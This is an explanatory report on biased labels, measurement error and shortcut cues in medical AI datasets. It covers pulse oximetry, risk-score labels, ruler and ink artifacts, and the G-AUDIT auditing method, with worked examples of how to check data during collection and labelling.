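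To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label used in training | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
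| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending than those selected by predicted costs.

The larger change given in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers started with the commercial product's scores and replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on illnesses from the following year, data that no model could have had in advance, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what retraining can achieve.

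Doctors could have corrected the scores when they decided whom to enrol, but they barely did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, which was not statistically significantly different from the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. With this label, Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at equal scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The study did not follow the patients whom the software did not select, so it shows who missed extra care but not how many of them were harmed.

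### Oxygen readings that are too high

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining red and infrared light through a finger or another part of the body. Melanin in darker skin absorbs some of the light and can distort the reading. Doctors can check the device's accuracy by measuring oxygen more directly in a blood sample from an artery.

In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with blood samples from Black and white patients. They looked for hidden low oxygen, where the oximeter showed 92% to 96% but the blood sample showed less than 88%. At the University of Michigan, they found it in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% from white patients, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). In a second set of hospitals,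 the figures were 17% and 6%. The full analysis covered 48,097 pairs of measurements from 10,001 patients, all receiving extra oxygen, according to HealthDay's *Pulse Oximeter Readings May Be Inaccurate in Black Patients* (2021). The rates may be different in healthier people.

A false reading can change treatment. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, warns that a hospital may send home a Black patient who is short of oxygen but has a reading of 92%. In the University of Michigan's *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk*, Sjoding also worries about people with emphysema, who can qualify for home oxygen if their reading is below 88%.

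Later research mostly supports the finding. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of studies in hospitals, concludes that hidden low oxygen is likely more common in Black patients than in white patients. It found suggestive but inconclusive evidence of differences in clinical harm. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites nine studies that found hidden low oxygen more often in Black patients, and one notable exception.

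A pulse oximeter's average error is a poor guide to how often it hides low oxygen. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, oximeters overstated oxygen by an average of 4.3 percentage points in Black children and 3.5 in white children. The averages differed by only 0.8 points, but the readings hid low oxygen in 9.6% of measurements in Black children and 5.8% in white children. Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would not solve the problem. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found that readings were also less consistent in Black patients. Even after an accurate reading, a later normal reading was more likely to hide low oxygen in Black patients than in white patients.

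These studies tested oximeters rather than models trained on their readings, but some of the consequences for a model follow from arithmetic. Suppose a hospital trains a model to warn of low oxygen, a fifth of the training measurements come from Black patients, and the Michigan rates apply to readings between 92% and 96%. If the labels come from blood samples and the model has only the oximeter reading to go on, it learns the average risk:

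0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.6%

That estimate is less than half the risk for Black patients. If the labels come from the oximeter itself, with readings below 88% counting as low, all these patients are labeled safe and the model learns a risk of zero. Adding more Black patients to the data would raise the first estimate but leave the second at zero.

As of December 2026, the FDA's new guidance on testing oximeters, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". It recommends testing on at least 150 people in three skin-tone groups, Healthcare Dive reported. The FDA wants manufacturers to assess skin tone both by eye, with a ten-shade scale, and by an objective measurement. In Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a great step forward but warn of unintended harm unless the agency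 refines it. They note that the problem was first reported nearly 40 years ago.

FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the oximeter guidance only as "under construction". In October 2026, the agency made finishing it a second-tier priority for the next 12 months, which means it plans to publish the guidance only if resources permit, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even final guidance would be non-binding. Better devices also would not correct the readings already in hospital records, and developers may keep training models on those readings for years.

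### Disease that nobody recorded

A diagnosis reaches a dataset only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor orders the right test and somebody reads the result correctly. If any step fails, a sick patient may enter the dataset as healthy. These steps can fail more often for some groups. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care, which includes tests that find disease.

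Suppose 10,000 patients from one group have chest scans and 1,000 of them have a disease, but doctors recorded it in only 700. The labels miss 30% of the cases, and a model that reproduces the labels exactly would miss the same 300 patients.

| | According to the labels | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 700 | 1,000 |
| Patients the model detects | 700 | 700 |
| Patients the model misses | 0 | 300 |
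| Sensitivity | 100% | 70% |

The model scores 100% on test data labeled by the same doctors, because the 300 patients the doctors missed count as healthy people correctly cleared. A better model might detect 950 of the 1,000 patients, including all 700 recorded cases. The test would count the other 250 as false alarms, so developers who relied on the score would choose the worse model.

Fairness measures that use the same labels can also miss the errors in them. Loftus, Russell and colleagues discuss two common measures in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). Equalised odds requires a model to classify people with the same true state equally well in every group. Calibration requires a given prediction to be right equally often in every group. A model usually can't satisfy both, but one that makes no errors does. The model in the table makes no errors according to the labels,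 so it passes both tests even though it misses 30% of the disease in one group.

Whether a model repeats doctors' missed diagnoses depends on which cases the doctors missed. If they missed all the early cases, the model can learn to classify early signs as healthy. If they missed 30% of cases at random, a model that flags scans when the probability of disease is above 50% will still flag unmistakable disease, because 70% of those scans are labelled correctly. But it would miss disease in borderline scans. If 60% of the scans with a similar appearance show disease, only 42% would be labelled as diseased, and the model would flag none of them. If the model can tell the groups apart, it would make this error only for the badly labelled group. Jones and Glocker found that a model's ability to tell groups apart affects how much harm wrong labels do.

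Annotators of street images can introduce the same kind of error. If they draw boxes around pedestrians from camera images alone, they may overlook a person in dark clothing at night. The detector then learns to treat such people as background, and a test on images labeled the same way does not count the misses. Annotators could find more of these people by also using a sensor that does not depend on visible light, such as a thermal camera.

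### Checking the labels

The most informative check compares the label or the model's score with an outcome from a separate source. Obermeyer and colleagues define the absence of bias as

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where R is the risk score and W and B are white and Black patients. At the same score, the average of Y should be the same for both groups. The result depends on what the examiner uses for Y. With cost as Y, the commercial product passed, and with chronic conditions as Y, it failed. An audit that used only the developer's own label would have found almost nothing.

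The outcome used to check a label should not share the label's source of error, and the system should not have changed that outcome. The care programme might have made its patients healthier, so the researchers ran extra tests to rule out a large effect. A deployed system can also change later labels by influencing who gets tested, which is a feedback loop.

Comparing an instrument's readings with a second measurement can show that the instrument is less accurate for some people. Doctors measure the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, partly by counting the interruptions that cause a 4% drop in blood oxygen, as measured by a pulse oximeter. Azarbarzin and colleagues identified interruptions from airflow instead, then checked what share of them met the oxygen rule. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that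 this share was 21% lower in Black participants than in white participants in one group of volunteers and 20% lower in another. A severity score based on heart rate showed no comparable racial difference. A model trained on the oxygen-based counts would tend to rate Black patients' sleep apnoea as milder than it is.

Where no separate outcome exists, an examiner can have experts relabel a sample. The experts should not see the old label, the model's output or, where possible, anything that reveals the patient's group. To find missed disease, they need to review mainly records the dataset marks as healthy. In the worked example, 300 of the 9,300 supposedly healthy patients have the disease, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 16 patients with it. Allowing for chance, finding 16 would suggest that the labels miss about 20% to 40% of cases. The examiner needs a similar sample from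 each group to tell whether the labels are worse for one of them.

Experts who re-label data may repeat the original mistake if they have the same training as the first labelers. They also cannot see a disease on a scan if it left no visible sign, and re-labeling old oximeter readings cannot correct the device's errors.

Having two annotators label each record independently is another way to find weak labels. Suppose each annotator misses 30% of 1,000 sick patients at random and neither raises false alarms. Both will find 490 of the patients, they will disagree about 420, and both will miss 90. They therefore disagree about 46% of the patients whom at least one marks as sick. This percentage is easier to compare between groups than disagreement across all records, which also rises with the share of people who are sick. A higher percentage in one group suggests harder cases or unclear instructions.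 But a low percentage can be misleading, because two annotators who miss the same 300 patients never disagree.

To check an instrument, the examiner needs its calibration records, which show how far its readings differed from a reference and whom the manufacturer tested it on. The most useful figures are the average error and the spread of the errors for each group, near the value at which doctors act. The examiner can't do this check if the dataset leaves out the device model.

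Manufacturers often publish too little for buyers to know whether an oximeter was tested on a range of skin tones. A Johns Hopkins-led team searched the FDA's public summaries of the oximeters it had cleared for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reported that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, although the FDA had recommended in 2013 that oximeters be tested on a range of skin tones. A summary without these terms does not prove that the manufacturer skipped the test.

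### When no measurement is free of error

Many conditions have no error-free reference for checking labels. Doctors diagnose depression and assess pain largely from what patients tell them. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has no single, precise measure. A sceptic can therefore object that when a label and a reference disagree, nobody can tell whether the label, the reference or both are wrong.

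With only two measures, the objection is often right. The oxygen rule might count fewer events in Black participants because the oximeter is less accurate for them or because their oxygen really falls less. The heart-rate score makes the first explanation more likely because it works differently and showed no comparable gap. It was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants in both groups of volunteers, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with either. However, the lack of a significant association does not prove that the oxygen-based scores are useless.

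Sometimes it is enough to know which way a reference is likely to be wrong. In the study of medical costs, the count of chronic conditions includes only those that doctors diagnosed. If doctors miss more disease in Black patients, the true gap in illness at the same score is larger than the measured gap, so underdiagnosis, the flaw a critic would most likely suspect, cannot explain the result.

Comparing the labels of two imperfect annotators can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. If their mistakes are independent, the total number of sick patients is roughly the product of the numbers they each found, divided by the number they both found. In the example above, that is 700 × 700 / 490 = 1,000, the correct total. If both miss the same 300 patients, the formula gives 700 × 700 / 700 = 700, which leaves out all 300. Annotators who work from different evidence, such as a scan and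 a tissue sample, are less likely to miss the same patients.

An examiner can also calculate a range for the model's true sensitivity. Let m be the share of disease that the labels miss, s the model's sensitivity on recorded cases and u its sensitivity on unrecorded ones. If the labels contain no false diagnoses, then

true sensitivity = (1 − m)s + mu

Suppose re-labelling indicates that the labels for one group miss between 20% and 40% of disease cases, and the model detects 90% of the recorded cases. If nothing is known about how many of the unrecorded cases the model detects, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. For a second group with the same 90% score, whose labels miss at most 5% of cases, the range is 85.5% to 90.5%. The ranges overlap, so the examiner cannot yet conclude that the model works worse for the first group, but the equal scores are not evidence that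 it works equally well for both.

The 16 cases that re-labelling uncovered can narrow the range. If the model detects 4 of them, u is about 25%, and with m at 30%, the estimated true sensitivity is 70.5%. Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to justify re-labelling a larger sample before anyone relies on the 90% figure.

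## Accidental cues that predict the label

A model can go wrong even when its dataset has enough patients of every kind and every diagnosis is correct. Suppose doctors at one clinic put a ruler beside a mole when they suspect cancer. Most of the clinic's photographs of cancers will then include a ruler, and a model can reduce its training error by responding to rulers instead of moles. Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it predicts the label in the dataset but does not reliably predict it in use. A test on other photographs from the same clinic will not expose the problem, because rulers predict cancer in those photographs too.

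### Ink marks and rulers in photographs of moles

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affected a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles, including 23 melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer), with and without ink. They also cropped the inked photographs to remove the marks.

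| Photographs | Melanomas found (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Specificity is the share of benign moles that the network correctly classified as benign. AUC, also used in the chest X-ray experiments, measures how reliably the network ranks melanomas above benign moles. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

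Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, each of which could lead to needless surgery. The same moles were tested with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. The researchers suggest as a possible cause that ink was more common on melanomas than on benign moles in the training images. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a case like this as "40% more false positives". That figure is roughly the rise in percentage points, and it makes the effect sound much smaller.

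The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.969 to 0.922. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it changes little when ink raises most of them together. But a clinic uses a fixed threshold, and the ink raised the scores of another 41 benign moles above it.

In a further test, Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added scale bars, the printed rulers that some cameras put on an image. Without a scale bar, the network correctly cleared 87.9% of benign moles. Four of the six manufacturers' designs reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%, while the other two caused no significant drop. An examiner who records only whether an image contains a scale bar could therefore fail to distinguish the designs that mislead the network from those that don't.

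ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a dataset of skin images from two clinics. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, while the other was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly included rulers in its photos to track how lesions grew. Both the camera and the ruler could therefore predict cancer, although neither has anything to do with the disease.

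Mathias Unberath, the senior researcher on the project, imagines using a model trained on these images in a smartphone app, where the camera is different and the picture contains no ruler. If the model has learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer, the ruler's absence will lower the score, and the model may miss melanomas. This error is more dangerous than the false alarms in the ink experiment. Collecting more images from the same two clinics would not help, because the new images would contain the same cues. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* states more generally that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning.

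### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that could recognise the disease in chest X-rays. Many of the teams had trained their models on images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They used 408 X-rays of infected patients from an online collection, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would then separate the infected patients from the rest.

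The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. The researchers then trained models on the Valencia images, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. These models also did well on new images from their own dataset and badly on the other one. Simpler networks had the same problem. Performance also dropped when models were tested only on cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so differences in what counted as a positive case did not explain the drop.

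The team mapped the parts of each image that most influenced the models' output. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which looked different in the two sources. The researchers swapped these letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The model's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, far more than after swaps of random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of an image, where they tended to appear in X-rays of infected patients, also raised the odds sharply.

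DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing can miss shortcuts too. Their models could recognise a patient's sex in images from either dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a model could use sex as a cue and still pass the external test. Shoulder position also differed in similar ways in the two datasets, so some of the performance the models kept on the Valencia data may have come from shortcuts. Although a large drop on outside data is good evidence of a problem, a small one is weaker evidence that the model detects the disease.

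Test questions for newer models can also contain shortcuts. *MedQA-MM* (2026) audited benchmarks that ask models questions about medical images, and its strongest evidence concerns cues in how the answer options are written. A model that uses these cues can score well without relying on the image.

### How much a cue reveals about the label

DeGrave and colleagues found these cues by examining trained models. G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing) is a method for finding suspicious cues in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues developed it at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA and described it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2026. G-AUDIT extends an earlier method for images that Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues introduced in *Data AUDIT* (2023).

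G-AUDIT starts with the attributes recorded for each case, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the camera. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it carries information about the label and a model can recognise it in the input. G-AUDIT measures the first property as utility and the second as detectability.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

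H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the attribute, and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a share p of images is malignant, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose half of 1,000 images are malignant, and a ruler appears in 400 of the malignant ones and 100 of the benign ones.

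| | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| No ruler | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| All images | 500 | 500 | 50% |

With p = 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit before taking the ruler into account. It falls to 0.72 bits both among images with a ruler, where p = 0.8, and among images without one, where p = 0.2. The ruler's utility is therefore 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits. It would be 0 if rulers were equally common in malignant and benign images, and 1 bit if they appeared in every malignant image and no benign one.

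A model that responded only to the ruler would get 800 of the 1,000 images right. At a clinic that never uses rulers, the same model would classify every mole as benign and miss every melanoma.

Utility falls quickly as the link between attribute and label weakens, so even a low value can matter. If rulers appeared in 300 malignant and 200 benign images, their utility would be only 0.03 bits, but a model using them alone would still be right 60% of the time. An examiner needs only the table of labels and attributes to calculate utility, and can do so for every column in seconds.

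### Whether a model can recognise the cue

A ruler outside the frame has the same utility as one in the picture, but it cannot bias a model whose only input is the picture. The examiner measures detectability by training a separate model to predict the attribute from the input, for example to detect whether a photograph contains a ruler.

The examiner uses cross-validation to keep overfitting from exaggerating the result. With three parts, or folds, the examiner trains a model on two and predicts the attribute for the third, then repeats this for the other two parts, so that each image's prediction comes from a model that never trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute A and these predictions Â.

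This calculation can give a false alarm when the attribute is correlated with the disease. Suppose somebody crops every ruler out of the 1,000 images. A model that recognises melanoma perfectly could predict "ruler" for every malignant image and "no ruler" for every benign one. It would be right for 800 images, even though none of them shows a ruler any more.

To avoid this mistake, the examiner looks at malignant and benign images separately. Among the 500 malignant images, the model guesses "ruler" every time, so its guesses say nothing about which ones really had a ruler. The same is true of the benign images, and the detectability is zero. Statisticians call this conditioning on the label:

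CMI(A; Â | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

CMI is conditional mutual information, the information that the predictions carry about the attribute beyond what the label gives. G-AUDIT implements this by training separate attribute models for each value of the label.

Pavlak and colleagues tested the idea with an "invisible artifact", leaving the images unchanged but giving them made-up tags that correlated with the diagnosis to varying degrees. When the correlation was strong enough, models predicted the tags well above chance. Once the team conditioned on the diagnosis, the tags no longer appeared detectable. Conditioning did not hide real cues, however. When the team added visual noise to the images, the method still detected noise so faint that a model trained to recognise it had an AUC of only 0.71.

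Conditioning on the label makes sense when the disease shapes the image, as a melanoma does. When the recorded facts lead to the label, conditioning can create an association that is absent among patients as a whole. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a severe injury, 100 have a severe infection, and 10 have both, as expected by chance. Every patient with either condition dies, and the rest survive. Across all patients, 10% of those with an injury have an infection, as do 10% of those without. Among the 190 who die, 10% of those with an injury have an infection, compared with 100% of those without. This difference appears only because the examiner looked at the dead separately.

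For data of this kind, G-AUDIT measures detectability without conditioning. An examiner who does not know the direction of influence can calculate detectability both with and without conditioning. The two results were fairly similar for the clinical texts that Drenkow and colleagues studied, where the direction was ambiguous.

### Skin images, clinical notes and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues first applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with the labels reduced to malignant or benign. They rescaled the scores and corrected them for chance, so the scores are not comparable with the 0.28 bits in the worked example.

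| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size ranked above age, sex and skin colour. An image's height has no medical meaning, but it can reveal which camera or clinic produced the picture. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, but models could still recover the original height and width. Age trailed the year and image size by less in utility than in detectability, because models could barely tell a patient's age from a picture of a lesion.

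The second dataset had 5,201 short extracts from medical records, which annotators had labelled for language that might stigmatise patients. The three tasks concerned a patient's credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour. For the last two, the note's medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model could thus learn that notes from certain departments tend to contain such language, then judge a new note by signs of its department.

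The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive-care records, each with 40 features from the patient's first 24 hours, and the task was to predict death. Many of the most detectable cues were missing values, such as a missing temperature. The use of a ventilator or of drugs that raise blood pressure was also highly detectable. These cues partly reflect how ill the patient is and partly what the staff decided to do. A hospital with different rules for taking temperatures or ordering tests would record different cues for equally ill patients.

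Drenkow and colleagues also used the intensive-care data to check the method. They trained six types of model to predict the attributes, then compared the detectability scores with how much information about each attribute they could recover from a model already trained to predict death. The two agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.92. This supports using detectability to anticipate what a diagnostic model will encode, although a model can encode an attribute without relying on it.

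### Estimating the worst case

A hospital deciding whether to use a dataset would learn little from a utility of 0.05, so Drenkow and colleagues offer an optional calibration that translates utility into a possible loss of AUC. They add an artificial cue that a model can always detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. The cue starts as an exact copy of the label, and they weaken the link by reversing the cue for a random share of cases. They train a diagnostic model at each strength of the link and test it twice, once with the same link as in training and once with the cue always indicating the wrong label.

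In the ruler example, the second test would put a ruler in every benign image and in no malignant one. The difference in AUC between the two tests estimates the largest drop in performance that a cue of that utility could cause. For the attributes with the highest utility in the skin images, the drop was about 0.2, which would lower a model's AUC from 0.90 to about 0.70. Some attributes in the intensive-care records could cause a similar drop.

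In most clinics the loss would probably be smaller. Real cues are harder to detect than a watermark, and a clinic is very unlikely to use rulers only for benign moles. The researchers call the estimate an approximate upper bound, and it is mainly useful for distinguishing cues that could do serious harm from those that could do little. Pavlak and colleagues' experiments support that use. Among artificial cues of equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses. The detectability test missed 4 of 36 combinations of cue and strength, but all four involved very light image compression and had almost no effect on the diagnostic models.

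A small loss of AUC can come with many more false alarms, as in the ink experiment. Calibration would therefore be more useful for safety if it also included errors at the threshold the finished product uses.

### Cues that nobody recorded

G-AUDIT can rank only the attributes in its table. The ISIC 2019 audit did not cover ink or rulers, so it could not have flagged the marks that misled the approved skin-cancer device. The 2023 study could flag them because it used HAM10000, another public collection, for which other researchers had recorded ink and rulers. After removing repeated pictures of the same lesion, Pavlak and colleagues had 7,387 images from two sites. They ranked the source of the data as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and ink. They left out age, sex and place on the body because these are clinically relevant.

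Missing values make this problem worse. In the ISIC 2019 audit, Drenkow and colleagues excluded every image that lacked any of the attributes. If one of two clinics never recorded skin type, excluding incomplete records would remove all of that clinic's images. The remaining images would all come from the other clinic's camera, so the camera would have a utility of zero, but a model trained on the full dataset could still use the camera as a shortcut. The intensive-care results suggest that it is better to treat "not recorded" as a value of its own and audit it.

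Other methods rely less on the records. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models designed to respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains that shortcut. This happened with COVIDx, an early open collection compiled by computer scientists, but not with three collections curated by medical professionals. The dataset doesn't have to record sharpness for this test to work, but someone has to suspect that sharpness is a shortcut before testing for it.

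*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a method that locates suspicious image regions without anyone having to mark them in advance, and tests across the whole dataset whether a model relies on them. Examiners can also search test results for groups of failures that share no recorded attribute. Both approaches need a trained model, so they come later than G-AUDIT and work best as a second check.

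Requiring several detection methods to agree reduces false alarms, but weak cues can then go undetected. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 methods on artificial data. Three reported accidental cues in data that had none, while a rule that required at least seven methods to agree gave no false alarms. But only five methods detected the weakest cue, so the rule would have missed it.

### Telling a shortcut from a medical sign

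A useful medical sign can also score high on utility and detectability. An irregular border around a mole would score high on both, and removing it would make the model worse. Similarly, the risk of melanoma rises with age, so a model may be right to take age into account. Drenkow and colleagues say that experts must decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a reasonable feature or a flaw in the dataset. It also helps to ask, as Jones and colleagues suggest, whether the link would survive in an unbiased setting. A link between age and melanoma probably would, but one between image height and melanoma would not.

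An attribute can be both an accidental cue and a real risk factor. Age, for example, changes the appearance of the retina and raises the risk of some eye diseases. *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) proposes checking whether a model gives older people higher disease scores than younger people when neither group has the disease. A real link between age and the disease cannot produce this pattern, since nobody in the comparison is ill. But the check assumes that the labels are correct. If doctors miss more early disease in older patients, more of the older people labeled healthy are actually ill, and a good model would give them higher scores.

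An examiner can also test whether a cue affects a model by training a new model on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. In the ruler example, 100 images from each of the four cells of the table would make such a balanced set. If the new model does better on the groups on which the original model did poorly, the original was probably using the ruler. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) made this comparison for several datasets, and balanced training substantially reduced the largest performance gap in every one. Balancing the ruler example would leave only 400 of the 1,000 images, so the examiner should compare the new model with one trained on 400 unbalanced images.

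With an existing model, the examiner can change only the cue, as the researchers did with ink. This is harder with age or sex. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to imitate changes in these traits and then test whether the model's predictions shift. The result depends on whether the generator changes only the intended trait.

### Low utility and unequal performance

Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in ISIC 2019, which means it gave almost no information about whether a lesion was malignant. The figure does not measure how accurately a model diagnoses patients, including those with darker skin.

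Suppose a dataset has 900 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and half the images in each group show malignant lesions, so skin colour has a utility of zero. A model trained on these images might still find 95% of melanomas on light skin and only 70% on dark skin, because it had few examples of dark skin. The utility would not reflect this gap, because it is calculated without using the model's errors. The counts described earlier would reveal the shortage of dark skin images, but finding the missed melanomas requires testing the model on each group separately.

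The score for skin colour also applies to only one dataset. For HAM10000, Pavlak and colleagues ranked skin type second among their concerns.

A shortcut based on one attribute can also harm a group defined by another. In the clinical notes, specialty was a stronger cue than race or sex, but the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. If a model uses specialty as a shortcut, its error rates will differ by sex and race even if it uses neither directly. Drenkow and colleagues make this point, and it is a good reason to compare error rates between groups even when their attributes rank low in an audit.

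## Checks during collection, labelling and cleaning

Developers can count subgroups, compare labels with a second source and rank suspicious cues before they evaluate a model. Each check is best done as soon as the information it needs is available, because later stages often discard that information. For example, a hospital collecting data knows which patients declined to take part, but the finished dataset contains only those who agreed.

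Research and practice have concentrated on later stages of the pipeline. *FairPrep* (2019) noted that much fairness research dealt with training and deployment and neglected data preparation. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 public code repositories that used fairness software and found that developers most often dealt with bias by constraining the model during training. Many users of the software also did not know how to check whether a fix had worked.

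### Design

During design, developers decide what the system will predict, for whom and from which data. They have not collected any data yet, so correcting a mistake takes little more work than rewriting a document.

The choice of label needs the closest look, because every later stage treats the label as the truth. The running example in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, by Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, is an invented hospital system that labels patients as high-risk if they have had more than 1.2 times the average number of complications for their age group. Suppose the average is 5 for patients over 70 and 1 for patients under 40. A 75-year-old with 6 complications is then not high-risk, while a 30-year-old with 2 is. This rule would be dangerous in a hospital that uses the label to decide who needs care most, though it might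 suit a study of unusual patients. No later count would reveal the problem, because the records could be complete and every label could follow the rule exactly.

Developers should also set their acceptance criteria at this stage, including minimum counts, because a team that sets those counts after collection will be tempted to match them to whatever it collected. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification, places data sources and acceptance criteria in its opening phase, before design and development.

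A short statement should record the intended use, the operating conditions, the relevant subgroups, the minimum count for each subgroup, and the reason for choosing the label. All later checks compare the data with this statement.

### Collection

Checks during collection can show who is missing from a dataset and why, while some of the gaps can still be filled. Some patients, for example, are never given a relevant medical test. According to TechTarget's *Medical testing inequities contribute to racial bias in AI*, research published in *PLOS Global Public Health* and work presented at a 2024 machine-learning conference found that Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to be tested for conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital can order a missing test while the patient is still there, but a developer who opens the file years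 later finds only an empty field or a record that lists the untested patient as free of sepsis.

Running counts show whether a subgroup will reach its minimum. Suppose a plan calls for 500 of 10,000 patients, or 5%, to be from one group. If only 20 of the first 1,000 patients are from that group, the dataset will end with 200 at the same rate. To reach 500, 480 of the remaining 9,000 patients must be from the group, or 5.3%, which a second clinic might provide. If nobody checks until 9,000 patients have joined, the dataset will have about 180 from the group, and 320 of the last 1,000, or 32%, would have to be from it.

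Very early counts can mislead. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups, where chance has a large effect. With 2 patients from the group among the first 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%, which includes the planned 5%. With 20 among 1,000, the range is about 1.2% to 3.1%, which is below the planned 5%, so the team has good reason to act.

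The collection log should show how many people were eligible, how many joined and why the others did not. It should also include the site, date and device model for each record, and a reason for each missing value, because an empty field could mean that the test was not done, the person declined it or the result was lost.

### Labelling

Merging annotators' judgements into one label usually discards the individual judgements. Suppose three annotators judge each scan and the majority decides the label. If they split two to one on 30% of women's scans and 10% of men's, the labels for women's scans are much less certain, but all the labels look equally reliable in the merged file.

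High agreement can hide a fault in the instructions. If annotators of street images were told to draw a box around everyone who is standing or walking, they would agree almost perfectly but leave out wheelchair users and people who have fallen in the road. A test set labelled the same way would not reveal that the detector misses these people, as with the pedestrians in dark clothing whom annotators overlook. Here the fault is in the wording of the task, because the images include these people and the annotators followed their instructions.

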